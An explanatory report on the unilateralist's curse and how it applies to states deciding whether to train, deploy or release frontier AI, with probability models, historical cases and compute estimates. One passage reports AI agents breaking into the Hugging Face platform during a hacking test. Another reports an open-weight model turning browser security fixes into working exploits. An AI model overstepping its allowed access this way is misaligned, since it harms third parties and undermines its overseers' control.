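# The Unilateralist's Curse Among States Deciding Whether to Build or Deploy Risky AI

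## The argument and the assumptions behind it

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take a harmful step too often when any one member can take it alone and each acts on its own judgment. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described the problem and proposed ways to correct it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The problem bears on AI because several states may each be able to build or deploy a dangerous system without the others' consent.

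In one of the opening scenarios of "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity", any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by emitting sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation considers the matter separately, and nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits of lower temperatures exceed the harms and goes ahead, and the global average temperature drops by almost one degree. A majority vote would have stopped the programme, but each nation could act alone, so the nineteen refusals did not prevent it.

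The general argument concerns a step that any one of several actors can take. The step's true value, V*, is its net benefit or harm to everyone. No actor observes V* directly, so each estimates it, and honest mistakes make some estimates too high and others too low. Each actor then follows a rule that looks sensible, taking the step if its estimate is above zero and holding back if it is below. If V* is negative, actors whose estimates are accurate or too low will hold back. But if even one actor overestimates V* enough to get an estimate above zero, it will take the step, and everyone will bear the consequences. The more actors there are, the more likely this is.

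Undue pessimism does much less damage than undue optimism. If the step is a good one, the group misses out on it only when every actor is too pessimistic at once. So even if each actor is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the step's value, the group leans towards action.

Bostrom and colleagues call the curse, in a sense, the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. Under that eighteenth-century result, a group becomes more reliable as it grows if its members are right more often than not and err independently. As a group grows, the average of its members' estimates becomes more accurate, but the highest estimate rises further above the truth. The highest estimate decides the outcome in a unilateralist situation, where each member can take or block a step whatever the others do.

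### The winner's curse

The idea comes from auctions. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described what economists now call the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains it with their example. Several oil companies want the drilling rights to one tract of land, and the rights are worth the same to whichever company gets them. Each company asks its own experts for an estimate. The estimates are right on average, but they vary a great deal because the amount of oil is hard to judge. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner has probably paid too much.

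Thaler also describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and paper clips to business students at Boston University. Each jar was worth $8.00. The students' average guess was only $5.13, but the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01, so winners lost about two dollars on average. The typical student's caution did not prevent this loss because the highest bidder set the price.

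In later experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, small groups of bidders, typically three to five, made a profit on average. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction, although the theory of rational bidding predicted a gain of $4.68. The larger groups bid more aggressively when they should have bid more carefully.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is suggestive but harder to interpret. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. Thaler acknowledges that such figures do not prove that anyone bid irrationally, but they do show how much more optimistic the highest bidder can be than the next.

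The curse depends on what kind of value is at stake. *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account of that year's economics prize, compares bidding for a charity dinner with a celebrity to bidding for a raw diamond. The dinner has a private value because it is worth whatever each bidder feels it is worth, so other people's bids are no evidence of a mistake. The diamond has a common value because every dealer plans to cut it and sell the stones. A dealer who wins learns that all the others valued it less. Robert Wilson, one of the prizewinners, showed that careful bidders therefore bid below their own best estimate, and lower still when uncertainty is greater. Most real auctions involve both kinds of value, and most government decisions about technology very likely do too.

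A bidder wants to buy only if the purchase will be good for the bidder, while a unilateralist wants to take the step only if it will be good for everyone. An oil company that overbids loses its own money, and one that does so repeatedly either learns or goes bankrupt. A unilateralist's mistake, by contrast, harms everyone the step affects, and steps such as cooling the planet are too rare for anyone to learn from practice. If anything, this makes the curse harder for governments to escape than for oil companies.

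### What the argument assumes

Several conditions that seem natural in the aerosol story need not hold elsewhere. The strongest is that all the actors want the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, leaves that notion fairly open in a note. The common good includes the wellbeing of all persons and other morally significant individuals, and may also include the distribution of wellbeing and things of value apart from wellbeing. This breadth conceals a difficulty, because the model requires a single V* about which the actors can be right or wrong. If two governments agree on every fact about aerosols but disagree about how much weight the worst-hit region deserves, neither has made an error that better evidence could correct.

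The argument also assumes that the value of the step does not depend on who takes it. This is nearly true of aerosols, since a given quantity released at a given place and height cools the planet by the same amount whichever country releases it, but it is much less obviously true of a weapon.

The argument also assumes that the actors' errors are independent. If all twenty nations rely on the same climate model, and the model is wrong, they will be wrong together. In the extreme case, where their errors are identical, a blunder is no more likely with twenty nations than with one. Bostrom and colleagues concede in the 2013 version that real actors are likely to have different starting beliefs and information that is not independent, and that allowing for this makes the calculation far more complex.

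Finally, one act has to be enough, whatever the others do. The curse is sharpest where nobody can undo the step. Reversible steps bring it on in a milder form: the group wastes resources on reversal, or the harm arrives before anyone notices, or the actors who disagree fall into a costly tug-of-war. (Where one actor can block a step that needs everyone, the same reasoning runs backwards and good steps fail too often.)

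The curse arises in the model even though every actor is public-spirited and equally likely to err in either direction. Selfishness and optimistic bias make matters worse. An optimistic bias would lead even a lone actor into harmful steps, though Bostrom and colleagues treat that as a separate problem from the curse. A pessimistic bias may sometimes offset the curse by accident. Giving every government better motives and better-calibrated advisers would therefore not remove the problem, although more accurate estimates would reduce it.

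Writers on AI do not always use "unilateralist's curse" in its original sense. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two rivals racing towards artificial general intelligence, uses the term for an incentive to act first. The worse an actor thinks a catastrophe would be, the sooner it has reason to deploy, provided that it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. This may well be a real danger, but the mechanism is different, because the actor most afraid of catastrophe moves first, whereas in the founding model the most optimistic actor does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) departs even further from the assumption that actors seek the common good, since its states act above all to secure their own survival.

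### Two historical cases

Bostrom and colleagues offer several examples from history. In early 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat found that uranium atoms release extra neutrons when they split, and he realized that a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. In *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, published by the National Security Archive, he recalls trying to push the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that German scientists might have fewer scruples. According to the CERN Courier, he told Wertenstein, a colleague in Warsaw, that a fission bomb was feasible, and then made the same argument to James Chadwick in Liverpool. By the end of 1939 he was doing experiments there, believing that Britain needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

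Bostrom and colleagues write that Rotblat thereby set off the British bomb project by himself. That probably overstates his role, because the project grew more directly out of a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in Birmingham in March 1940. Their work does support the claim that several people could have taken the same step, so one person's silence could not have prevented it for long. Leo Szilard, who observed the same release of neutrons in New York in March 1939, had hoped that laboratories in America, England and France would agree to keep the result secret.

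The case is most useful as an example of motive, because Rotblat acted from conscience and against his own inclination, on a factual belief that turned out to be wrong. After he reached Los Alamos in 1944, he saw how vast an effort even the Americans needed and came to think his fear of a German bomb "ungrounded". He resigned late that year on learning that Germany had long since abandoned its project. Bostrom and colleagues caution that it may be too soon to judge whether his original step was a mistake.

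Rotblat's case fits the model poorly in other respects. By his own account, most of the scientists who began the work reasoned as he did, so his error was a shared one. His estimate also depended on what a rival was about to do, which the model does not include. He did not think a world with atomic bombs was good, but he thought a world in which only Hitler had them would be worse.

Australia's rabbits show how widely one small act can affect others. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin had rabbits sent from England to his estate in Victoria, reportedly saying that a few of them "could do little harm". *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro et al., 2022) compared the genes of 187 rabbits from Australasia, Britain and France and from domestic breeds. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to one closely related group,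 which the paper traced to the 24 rabbits sent to Austin. Their descendants spread at about 100 kilometres a year, and rabbits now cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million a year.

Austin honestly misjudged the harm, and nobody else had to agree with him. Yet he wanted the rabbits for hunting, a private gain that the rest of the world did not share, and he was far from the only one to take the step. Settlers had been bringing rabbits to Australia since 1788, and nearly all of those populations died out or stayed where they were. Alves and colleagues attribute the difference to ancestry, because the earlier animals were mostly domestic and Austin's were partly wild. The value of the step therefore depended on who took it, because their rabbits differed. Seventy years of harmless introductions may also have made his optimism reasonable.

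Neither man fits the model exactly, but the two cases support the narrower and still useful claim that sincere people with incomplete evidence do take highly consequential steps alone, and that the disagreement of others does not always stop them.

### How states enter

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity, under which actors in a unilateralist situation should reduce how often they act alone by enough to cancel the curse. One way to follow it is to defer to existing institutions, such as the law. This can work within a country. If ten laboratories could each release a dangerous organism, a statute can give the decision to one regulator. The regulator may still be wrong, but the outcome no longer depends on the most optimistic of ten opinions.

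Deferring to national law does not solve the problem across borders. Many international issues have no relevant international law, and Bostrom and colleagues write that deference to national law would then "merely create a new unilateralist situation between nations", in which the nation that rates the step highest is the most likely to allow it. "Merely" is perhaps a little strong. If a hundred laboratories in twenty countries obey their governments, the number of separate deciders falls from a hundred to twenty, which should help somewhat. But the decision still belongs to the most optimistic of those governments, which has the resources of a state.

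A state builds frontier AI when it trains one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, or lets a company under its jurisdiction do so. It deploys such a system when it uses it in government, the armed forces or products for the public, or allows its release to others. A government that forbids either step binds the laboratories on its own territory. If another capable government judges the same step worthwhile, the ban may change where the step happens without preventing it.

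## How the number of actors and the spread of their errors set the outcome

In a simple model of the curse, each of N actors sees the true value of acting, V*, plus a random error d, and acts if the sum is above zero. The errors are independent and follow the same distribution. Its cumulative distribution function, F(d), gives the probability that an error is no larger than d.

If V* is negative, an actor goes wrong only when d exceeds −V*. The probability of this is

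p = 1 − F(−V*)

The group avoids the harm only if all N actors hold back. Each does so with probability 1 − p, and because the errors are independent, these probabilities multiply. The chance that at least one actor takes the step is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of errors fall between −1 and 1. They set V* at −1, which makes the harm as large as a typical error. They publish curves but few exact values, so most of the numbers below were calculated for this report from their formula.

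One actor takes this harmful step 15.9% of the time. Two actors both hold back with probability 0.841 × 0.841, or 0.708, so the chance that at least one acts is 29.2%. The chance is 49.9% with four actors, 57.8% with five and 96.8% with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50% at four actors, but it first does so at five. Twenty is the number of nations in their aerosol scenario. If those nations' estimates were this uncertain, a harmful cooling programme would go ahead almost every time, even though each nation judged correctly 84% of the time.

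The first few additional actors raise the chance of a mistake the most. A second adds about 13 percentage points, and a twentieth adds less than one. The risk is much higher when five states can build a dangerous system than when only one can, but going from twenty states to twenty-five would change little in this example.

The number of actors, N, is easy to underestimate. By Bostrom and colleagues' account, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works until the late 1970s, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was more harmful than spreading the design. Counting only the four governments would therefore have made N too low.

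### Spread and harm

For a given number of actors with normal errors centred on zero, the chance that someone acts depends on the size of the harm relative to the spread of the estimates. With five actors and V* = −1, halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 lowers that chance from 57.8% to 10.9%, while doubling it to 2 raises the chance to 84.2%. Doubling the harm has the same effect as halving the spread, so V* = −2 with a standard deviation of 1 also gives 10.9%.

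As a rough comparison, removing four of the five actors would cut the chance that at least one goes ahead from 57.8% to 15.9%, while halving everyone's error would cut it to 10.9% with all five still able to act. Better evidence can therefore reduce the risk more than removing most of the actors, at least when the harm is about as large as the error. Halving the error may be harder, though.

The curse is worst for steps that are bad but not obviously bad. The expected loss is the chance that someone acts multiplied by the harm. For five actors whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.42 when the step's true value V* is −0.5, 0.58 when V* is −1 and 0.22 when V* is −2. The loss is greatest when the harm is close to one standard deviation. Less harmful steps are taken more often but do less damage, and more harmful ones usually deter every actor.

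A catastrophic outcome makes action unlikely only if the actors can tell that it would be catastrophic. If V* is −100 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 100, the chance of action is again 57.8%, and the expected loss is a hundred times as large. New technologies whose worst effects nobody has observed may well combine a large possible harm with equally large disagreement about it.

Bostrom and colleagues also prove that, for any distribution of errors, P climbs towards 1 as N grows, unless there is an upper limit on how far an actor can overestimate and the harm exceeds it, in which case P stays at zero. The small number of states matters more than this limit. If the harm is three standard deviations, the chance that at least one of twenty actors takes the step is only 2.7%, and even odds would require more than 500 actors.

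If actors generally lean towards caution, it takes more of them to produce the effect, but the effect remains. When every actor's estimate is on average half a standard deviation too low, the chance that at least one takes the step with V* = −1 is 29.2% with five actors and 74.9% with twenty.

### Why good steps seldom fail

If V* is +1, each actor still has a 15.9% chance of misjudging the step, and the chance that at least one of five does so is still 57.8%. But a good step is missed only if all five err, which happens about once in ten thousand times, compared with about one time in six for a lone actor.

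In a note to the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues give the group's expected value in both cases as V*(1 − F(−V*)^N). The term in brackets is close to 1 for a good step, so the group gets nearly the full benefit. For a bad step, it is the chance of a blunder.

Whether several actors do better or worse than one therefore depends on which steps come up. Suppose the steps' true values also follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so that good and bad steps are equally common. An actor who always knew the true value would gain 0.40 per step on average, while one actor following its own estimate gains 0.28. Two actors also gain 0.28, because the good steps that the second one adds exactly make up for the bad ones. Five actors gain 0.21 and twenty gain 0.09. Under these assumptions, the average gain starts to fall with the third actor. It starts to fall with the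 second if bad steps are more common than good ones, or do more harm than good ones do good.

In a reply to the founding paper, Armstrong (2016) argues that society often gains from lone optimists. Innovators pursue projects that most people think are worthless, and most of those projects are. The curse may therefore be a fair warning to an individual entrepreneur, who will probably fail, but not a reason to want fewer people to try. Armstrong adds that markets, courts, politics and academia make use of people's biases and do not depend on everyone reasoning well.

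This argument works for start-ups, where a failure mostly hurts the people who chose the risk and a success benefits many others. In the model's terms, trying has a positive V* for society even when the founder is too optimistic. The argument does not carry over to a step whose failure would harm everyone, because the main harm then comes from the many failures, and one may be enough to cause a disaster.

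### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the exact form of Condorcet's theorem, which concerns a majority vote between two alternatives, one of which is correct. If the voters are independent and all have the same probability of being right, above one half, the chance that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

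If each juror independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 64.8% of the time in a jury of three, about 75% in a jury of eleven and about 98% in a jury of 101. As the jury grows, the share of jurors who are right tends to settle near 60%, so it is less likely to fall below half.

Bostrom and colleagues describe Condorcet's theorem in terms of the average estimate. This is looser than Condorcet's own statement about majorities, but both hold because errors average out. If one estimate has a standard deviation of σ, the average of N independent estimates has a standard deviation of σ/√N. With σ = 1, that is 0.45 for five actors and 0.22 for twenty.

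The highest estimate tends to rise as the number of actors grows. With σ = 1, it is on average 0.56 above the true value with two actors, 1.16 above with five and 1.87 above with twenty. If the true value V* is −1, the highest estimate is on average still below zero with three actors and just above it with four, which fits the near-even odds found for four.

### When the errors are not independent

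The theorem and the curse both rely on decision-makers erring independently, which real ones seldom do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that common causes can correlate people's errors even when they do not influence one another. Voters in a secret ballot may have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same hot and noisy room. Two governments that never communicate may likewise have read the same published safety tests and trained their advisers in the same few universities.

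A simple version of shared error is not difficult to add to the model. Split each actor's error into a part s that all the actors have in common and a private part that differs between them. Let h be the probability density of the shared part and G the cumulative distribution function of the private part. For a given s, an actor holds back if its private error is no larger than −V* − s, and all N hold back with probability G(−V* − s)^N. Averaging over the possible values of s gives

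P = 1 − ∫ G(−V* − s)^N h(s) ds

The table applies this formula to V* = −1, with normal errors whose total standard deviation is 1 in every case. The figures are original calculations, not taken from the founding paper. "Half shared" means that half of the variance comes from the common part of the error.

| Actors able to act | Independent errors | Half shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
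| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 25.5% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 37.3% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 41.4% | 15.9% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 53.9% | 15.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 65.4% | 15.9% |

When half the variance in the actors' errors is shared, five actors are about as dangerous as three independent ones, and twenty are about as dangerous as six. Counting capable states will therefore overstate the curse if those states learn about the risk from the same sources. But the curse persists even when nine tenths of the variance is shared. Five actors then have about a 26% chance of a blunder, compared with 15.9% for one actor.

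When actors share part of their error, the risk varies widely around its average. For the five actors with half the variance shared, the chance that somebody acts is 87% if the common part of the error is one of its own standard deviations too optimistic, and 4% if it is equally far on the pessimistic side. Shared error makes blunders rarer on average in this example, but when the common source is too optimistic, most of the group is too optimistic as well.

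Shared errors leave each actor in the table as likely to be wrong as before, and the group is safer only because it has fewer separate chances to go wrong. They also make the group more likely to miss a good step. With V* = +1, five actors with independent errors miss a good step 0.01% of the time. They miss it about 1.5% of the time when half the variance is shared, and 15.9% of the time when their errors are identical.

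Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, examine an extreme form of the problem, in which jurors all see the same evidence and differ only in how they interpret it. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, adding jurors cannot correct for this, because every juror considers the same hair. Dietrich and List prove that, as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is typically below 1. Earlier models with correlated votes mostly kept Condorcet's result, provided the correlation was not too strong.

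Their set-up also shows which kind of error makes the curse worse. Suppose that a step is harmful, that the common evidence points the right way 90% of the time, and that each actor reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time, whichever way it points. A single actor takes the step 26% of the time. If any of five actors can take it alone, the chance rises to 70.5%, and it approaches 100% as more actors are added, since someone will eventually misread even excellent evidence. Private misreadings are therefore the main danger when actors can act alone. A large group deciding by majority vote would go wrong only 10% of the time, because voting nearly eliminates the effect of private misreadings and leaves the error in the common evidence.

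Shared error also changes how much weight other people's refusals deserve. *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a population in which most people follow one guru. Actions the guru supports count as "multilateral" and actions the guru opposes count as "unilateral", although the majority amounts to little more than one opinion. The post adds that agreement among forecasters whose judgments seldom correlate deserves extra weight. In the aerosol story, nineteen refusals based on separate studies should give the twentieth nation serious pause. Nineteen refusals based on one climate model should give it less, but still some, since nineteen governments have at least looked at the model and found nothing to object to.

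### Repeated decisions

The figures so far concern a single decision, but Bostrom and colleagues note that some groups face these situations regularly. For example, several news organisations may hold the same sensitive government documents, and any one of them can make the contents public. If N actors face k separate harmful steps of equal value and make independent errors each time, the probability that no one takes any of the steps is F(−V*)^(Nk). Five actors facing ten steps therefore have the same chance of avoiding every mistake as fifty actors facing one.

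Small risks add up quickly over repeated decisions. At least one of five actors takes a step with V* = −2 only 10.9% of the time, but over ten such steps the chance of at least one blunder is 68.4%, compared with 20.6% for a lone actor. With V* = −3, the chance for five actors is only 0.7% per step, but it reaches 49% over a hundred steps.

Repeated decisions compound the risk most when each is based on new evidence, because each can then bring a fresh error. If a government's optimism comes from habit, it will judge the tenth step much as it judged the first, and ten decisions will carry far fewer than ten independent chances of error.

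Something similar happens when actors reconsider the same step repeatedly. A state that refuses one year can approve the next, and an irreversible step needs approval only once. If five states review the same dangerous project every year and make new errors each time, the chance that at least one of them has approved it keeps rising even though the project is no better. Reviews that correct old errors counteract this by bringing the estimates closer to V* and narrowing their spread. It is unclear which effect is stronger, and the answer probably depends on the technology.

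### Whether people follow their own estimates

All these figures assume that each actor follows its own estimate without considering when its choice would matter. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post that restates the problem in terms of game theory, shows that perfectly rational and altruistic actors would not all do this. An actor's choice matters only if nobody else acts. If the others are following their own impressions and none of them acts, they must all have formed a bad impression of the step. An actor who is no better informed than they are should then distrust its own good impression.

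In one equilibrium in the post, actors with a good impression take the step only some of the time, and less often as the group grows. The chance of a harmful step then levels off instead of climbing towards 1. The level depends on how accurate the impressions are and how bad a mistake would be. According to the post, it can be close to zero or close to one, so rationality limits the curse but does not reliably remove it.

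*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with 847 more. Some presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges; in others, members of the public played economic games. In every experiment, the people who could bring about an event had the same goal but different information, as in the model.

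Participants often followed the naive rule of going ahead when the event looked only slightly better than the alternative on their own information, even though others might know more. This led them to act too often. Some participants also declined events that looked desirable because they were reluctant to be solely responsible for a bad outcome. The naive rule usually had the stronger effect, but the fear of responsibility reduced the excess action when only a few people could bring the event about and they knew that the stakes were high.

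The states that can build the most capable AI systems are also few and face high stakes, so the model's percentages may be somewhat too high for them. That would not follow if governments spread responsibility across so many officials and committees that nobody feels it personally. The experiments tested individuals, and a cabinet may be bolder or more cautious than its members.

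## Which national decisions on frontier AI fit the model

A government deciding whether to build or deploy risky AI faces several decisions, and the model fits some better than others. The government can permit a training run for a more capable system, a long computation that adjusts the system's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It can deploy the finished system or let a company do so. It can allow a developer to publish the weights, after which anyone can download and run the system. It can also let developers hand AI research over to AI systems, which might then improve their successors faster than people could.

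The curse is strongest when one state can act alone, the effects reach everyone, nobody can undo the step, and other states learn of it too late to object. The table gives a rough judgment on each point.

| Decision | Can one state do it alone? | Do the effects reach everyone? | Can anyone undo it? | Can others see it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitting a more capable training run | Yes, with enough chips | Mostly through later steps | Largely, until others copy the methods | They can see the building, hardly the run |
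| Deploying a system | Yes | Depends on the use | Access yes, past harm no | Public products at launch, secret uses seldom |
| Releasing the weights | Yes | Yes | No | No, only afterwards |
| Letting AI do AI research | Yes, with a strong model | Through the systems that result | Partly | Hardly |

### The four decisions compared

Releasing a model's weights comes closest to the aerosol programme. The file is the same whoever publishes it, one release is enough, and no government can recall the copies. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an example from October 2026. GLM-5.3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai has published, turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This cost roughly $1,000 per release. Someone in any country could repeat it,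 whatever that country's government thought of Z.ai's decision.

That does not prove the release was a mistake, because defenders can use the same model to find flaws, and countries with few chips gain a system they could not have built. The curse also applies mainly to whoever first releases a model at a given level of capability, since that model changes what people everywhere can do, while a second of similar strength adds much less.

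Deployment is easier to reverse if the developer keeps the weights and lets users reach the model over the internet. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 this way. A government can order the developer to shut off access, although any harm already done remains. A system that sorts tax returns mostly affects one country, but one that attacks computer networks may affect many. Most governments would also judge a military AI system differently in their own hands than in a rival's, so the assumption that V* does not depend on who acts often fails here.

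A training run does little to the outside world by itself. The danger comes from what may follow, for instance if someone steals the weights or the developer deploys the system because it has already paid for it. Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, according to an August report by the evaluation organisation METR. A government can still stop a run and delete the weights, but the engineers will keep what they learned.

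Other states can often see where a large run might happen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power supply for computing and the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing capacity. The estimate draws on satellite images, a model of power use based on cooling equipment, company disclosures and data on chips. It does not show what the site is computing. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are closely entwined and often identical in function, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets.

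The decision to let AI do AI research is the hardest to observe. Such research needs no separate building and has no launch date, so outsiders mostly depend on what developers choose to report. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems.

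Research automation also fits the model awkwardly because governments never have to make a clear decision about it. A company may let its models write code, then run experiments, then choose which experiments to run, while the government does nothing. This looks more like the repeated decisions discussed above than a single decision. Each extension can be small and reversible, but each is another chance to misjudge the danger.

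### How many states can act now

The best estimate is that two states, the United States and China, can train frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. Epoch AI had earlier found that Germany, Japan and France, long leaders in scientific supercomputing, held only marginal shares of AI computing in May 2025.

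The writer Dror Poleg charted a different measure, the estimated computation used to train the models in Epoch's database. Poleg found that, as of August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

Counts of models give a longer list of states. Stanford HAI attributes 50 notable models in 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, five to South Korea, and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. (The web version gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China.) Counting Hong Kong with China leaves six states. But "notable" is a loose standard that Epoch's staff apply by hand, and a model can qualify because it is historically significant or widely cited, even if it isn't among the most capable. The count also assigns models to the countries where their authors work, so a model with authors in several countries can count more than once.

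Whether two states or six belong in the count matters a good deal. In the earlier example with V* at −1, going from two actors to six raises the chance of a harmful step from 29.2% to 64.5%, or from 25.5% to about 45% if the actors share half the variance of their errors. These percentages are not forecasts for AI, since nobody knows the true values.

China's place among the states able to build frontier AI is less secure than its models suggest. Its Horinger data centre has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest for AI. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of these chips in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.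 If the most dangerous systems require the largest data centres, only one state may be able to build them for some time.

Yet China gets more out of its hardware than these comparisons imply. Stanford HAI put the lead of the best American model over its closest Chinese rival at 2.7% in March 2026. Chinese capacity is also hard to measure. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because the data cover only verified systems and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, and its median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of the country's total. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), customers can rent many supercomputers remotely, so a machine's location does not determine who uses it. A state with few chips at home may therefore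 be able to act using chips abroad.

Other states are trying to join. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the American lead fragile because grid limits, permitting rules and political opposition are slowing data centre construction while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that European AI data centre capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, with France having the largest share. The forecast assumes that developers will complete most of their announced projects, which they may not.

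### How the count grows as capability spreads

Far more states can use a model than can train one, and publishing weights widens that gap. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers identified the open model with the highest score on their index, which combines many tests of ability. They then found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that open model, meaning that the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples they drew to represent uncertainty in the scores.

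This test is generous to open models. When Epoch's researchers required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months. On average the open models were 8 points behind, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days later.

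The true lag may well be longer. Epoch's researchers point out that closed companies do not always release their best systems, and that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares the two kinds of test and suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that outside firms hosting open models for private testing may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. The lag also varies by task. In October 2026 Epoch's researchers put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where GLM-5.3 was the best open model.

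The difference between four months and eight is not very important when counting the states that could act. If only two governments can produce a system with some dangerous ability, and both keep it closed, dozens of other states could still obtain a comparable system within a year if the recent pattern holds. Most of them would not need large data centres, since Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less. In the earlier example, at least one member of a group of twenty was likely to take the harmful step, even when the members shared half the variance of their errors.

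This growth depends on a separate decision to publish the weights. Many of the strongest open models in Epoch's data come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. If China stopped its developers from publishing, and American developers did not fill the gap, the number of states able to deploy a near-frontier system would grow much more slowly. A government that permits release can therefore multiply the number of governments that must decide whether to deploy.

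It is also unclear whether open developers would stay behind if the leaders paused. Followers sometimes learn by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If open developers rely heavily on distillation, they would slow down when the leaders did. Otherwise they would catch up after a few months, and the leaders' restraint would have achieved little more than that delay.

### How far governments' judgments differ

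President Trump has given the clearest official statements against slowing down. On 13 September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, Trump told reporters in Ireland that he did not want to lose America's edge over China. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details, and that he argued winning would itself help with the risks. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) quotes him blaming "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". Later that month he repeated that he would not slow the AI race, according to Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*, a Romanian news report. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, according to Mint's *Trump’s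 AI game plan*.

These remarks combine two different reasons for refusing to slow down. The claim that the feared outcomes "won't happen" is a factual judgment, close to a high estimate of V*. The claim that America must win is mainly about private gain, which the model leaves out. A government could hold either view without the other, so the refusal to slow down is weaker evidence of an optimistic error than it first appears.

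The European Union has gone further in binding developers by law. The first measures of its AI Act took effect in 2025. That same year, according to Stanford HAI, an American executive order rescinded earlier AI directives to remove regulatory barriers. European governments evidently see more need for rules than the White House does, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review.

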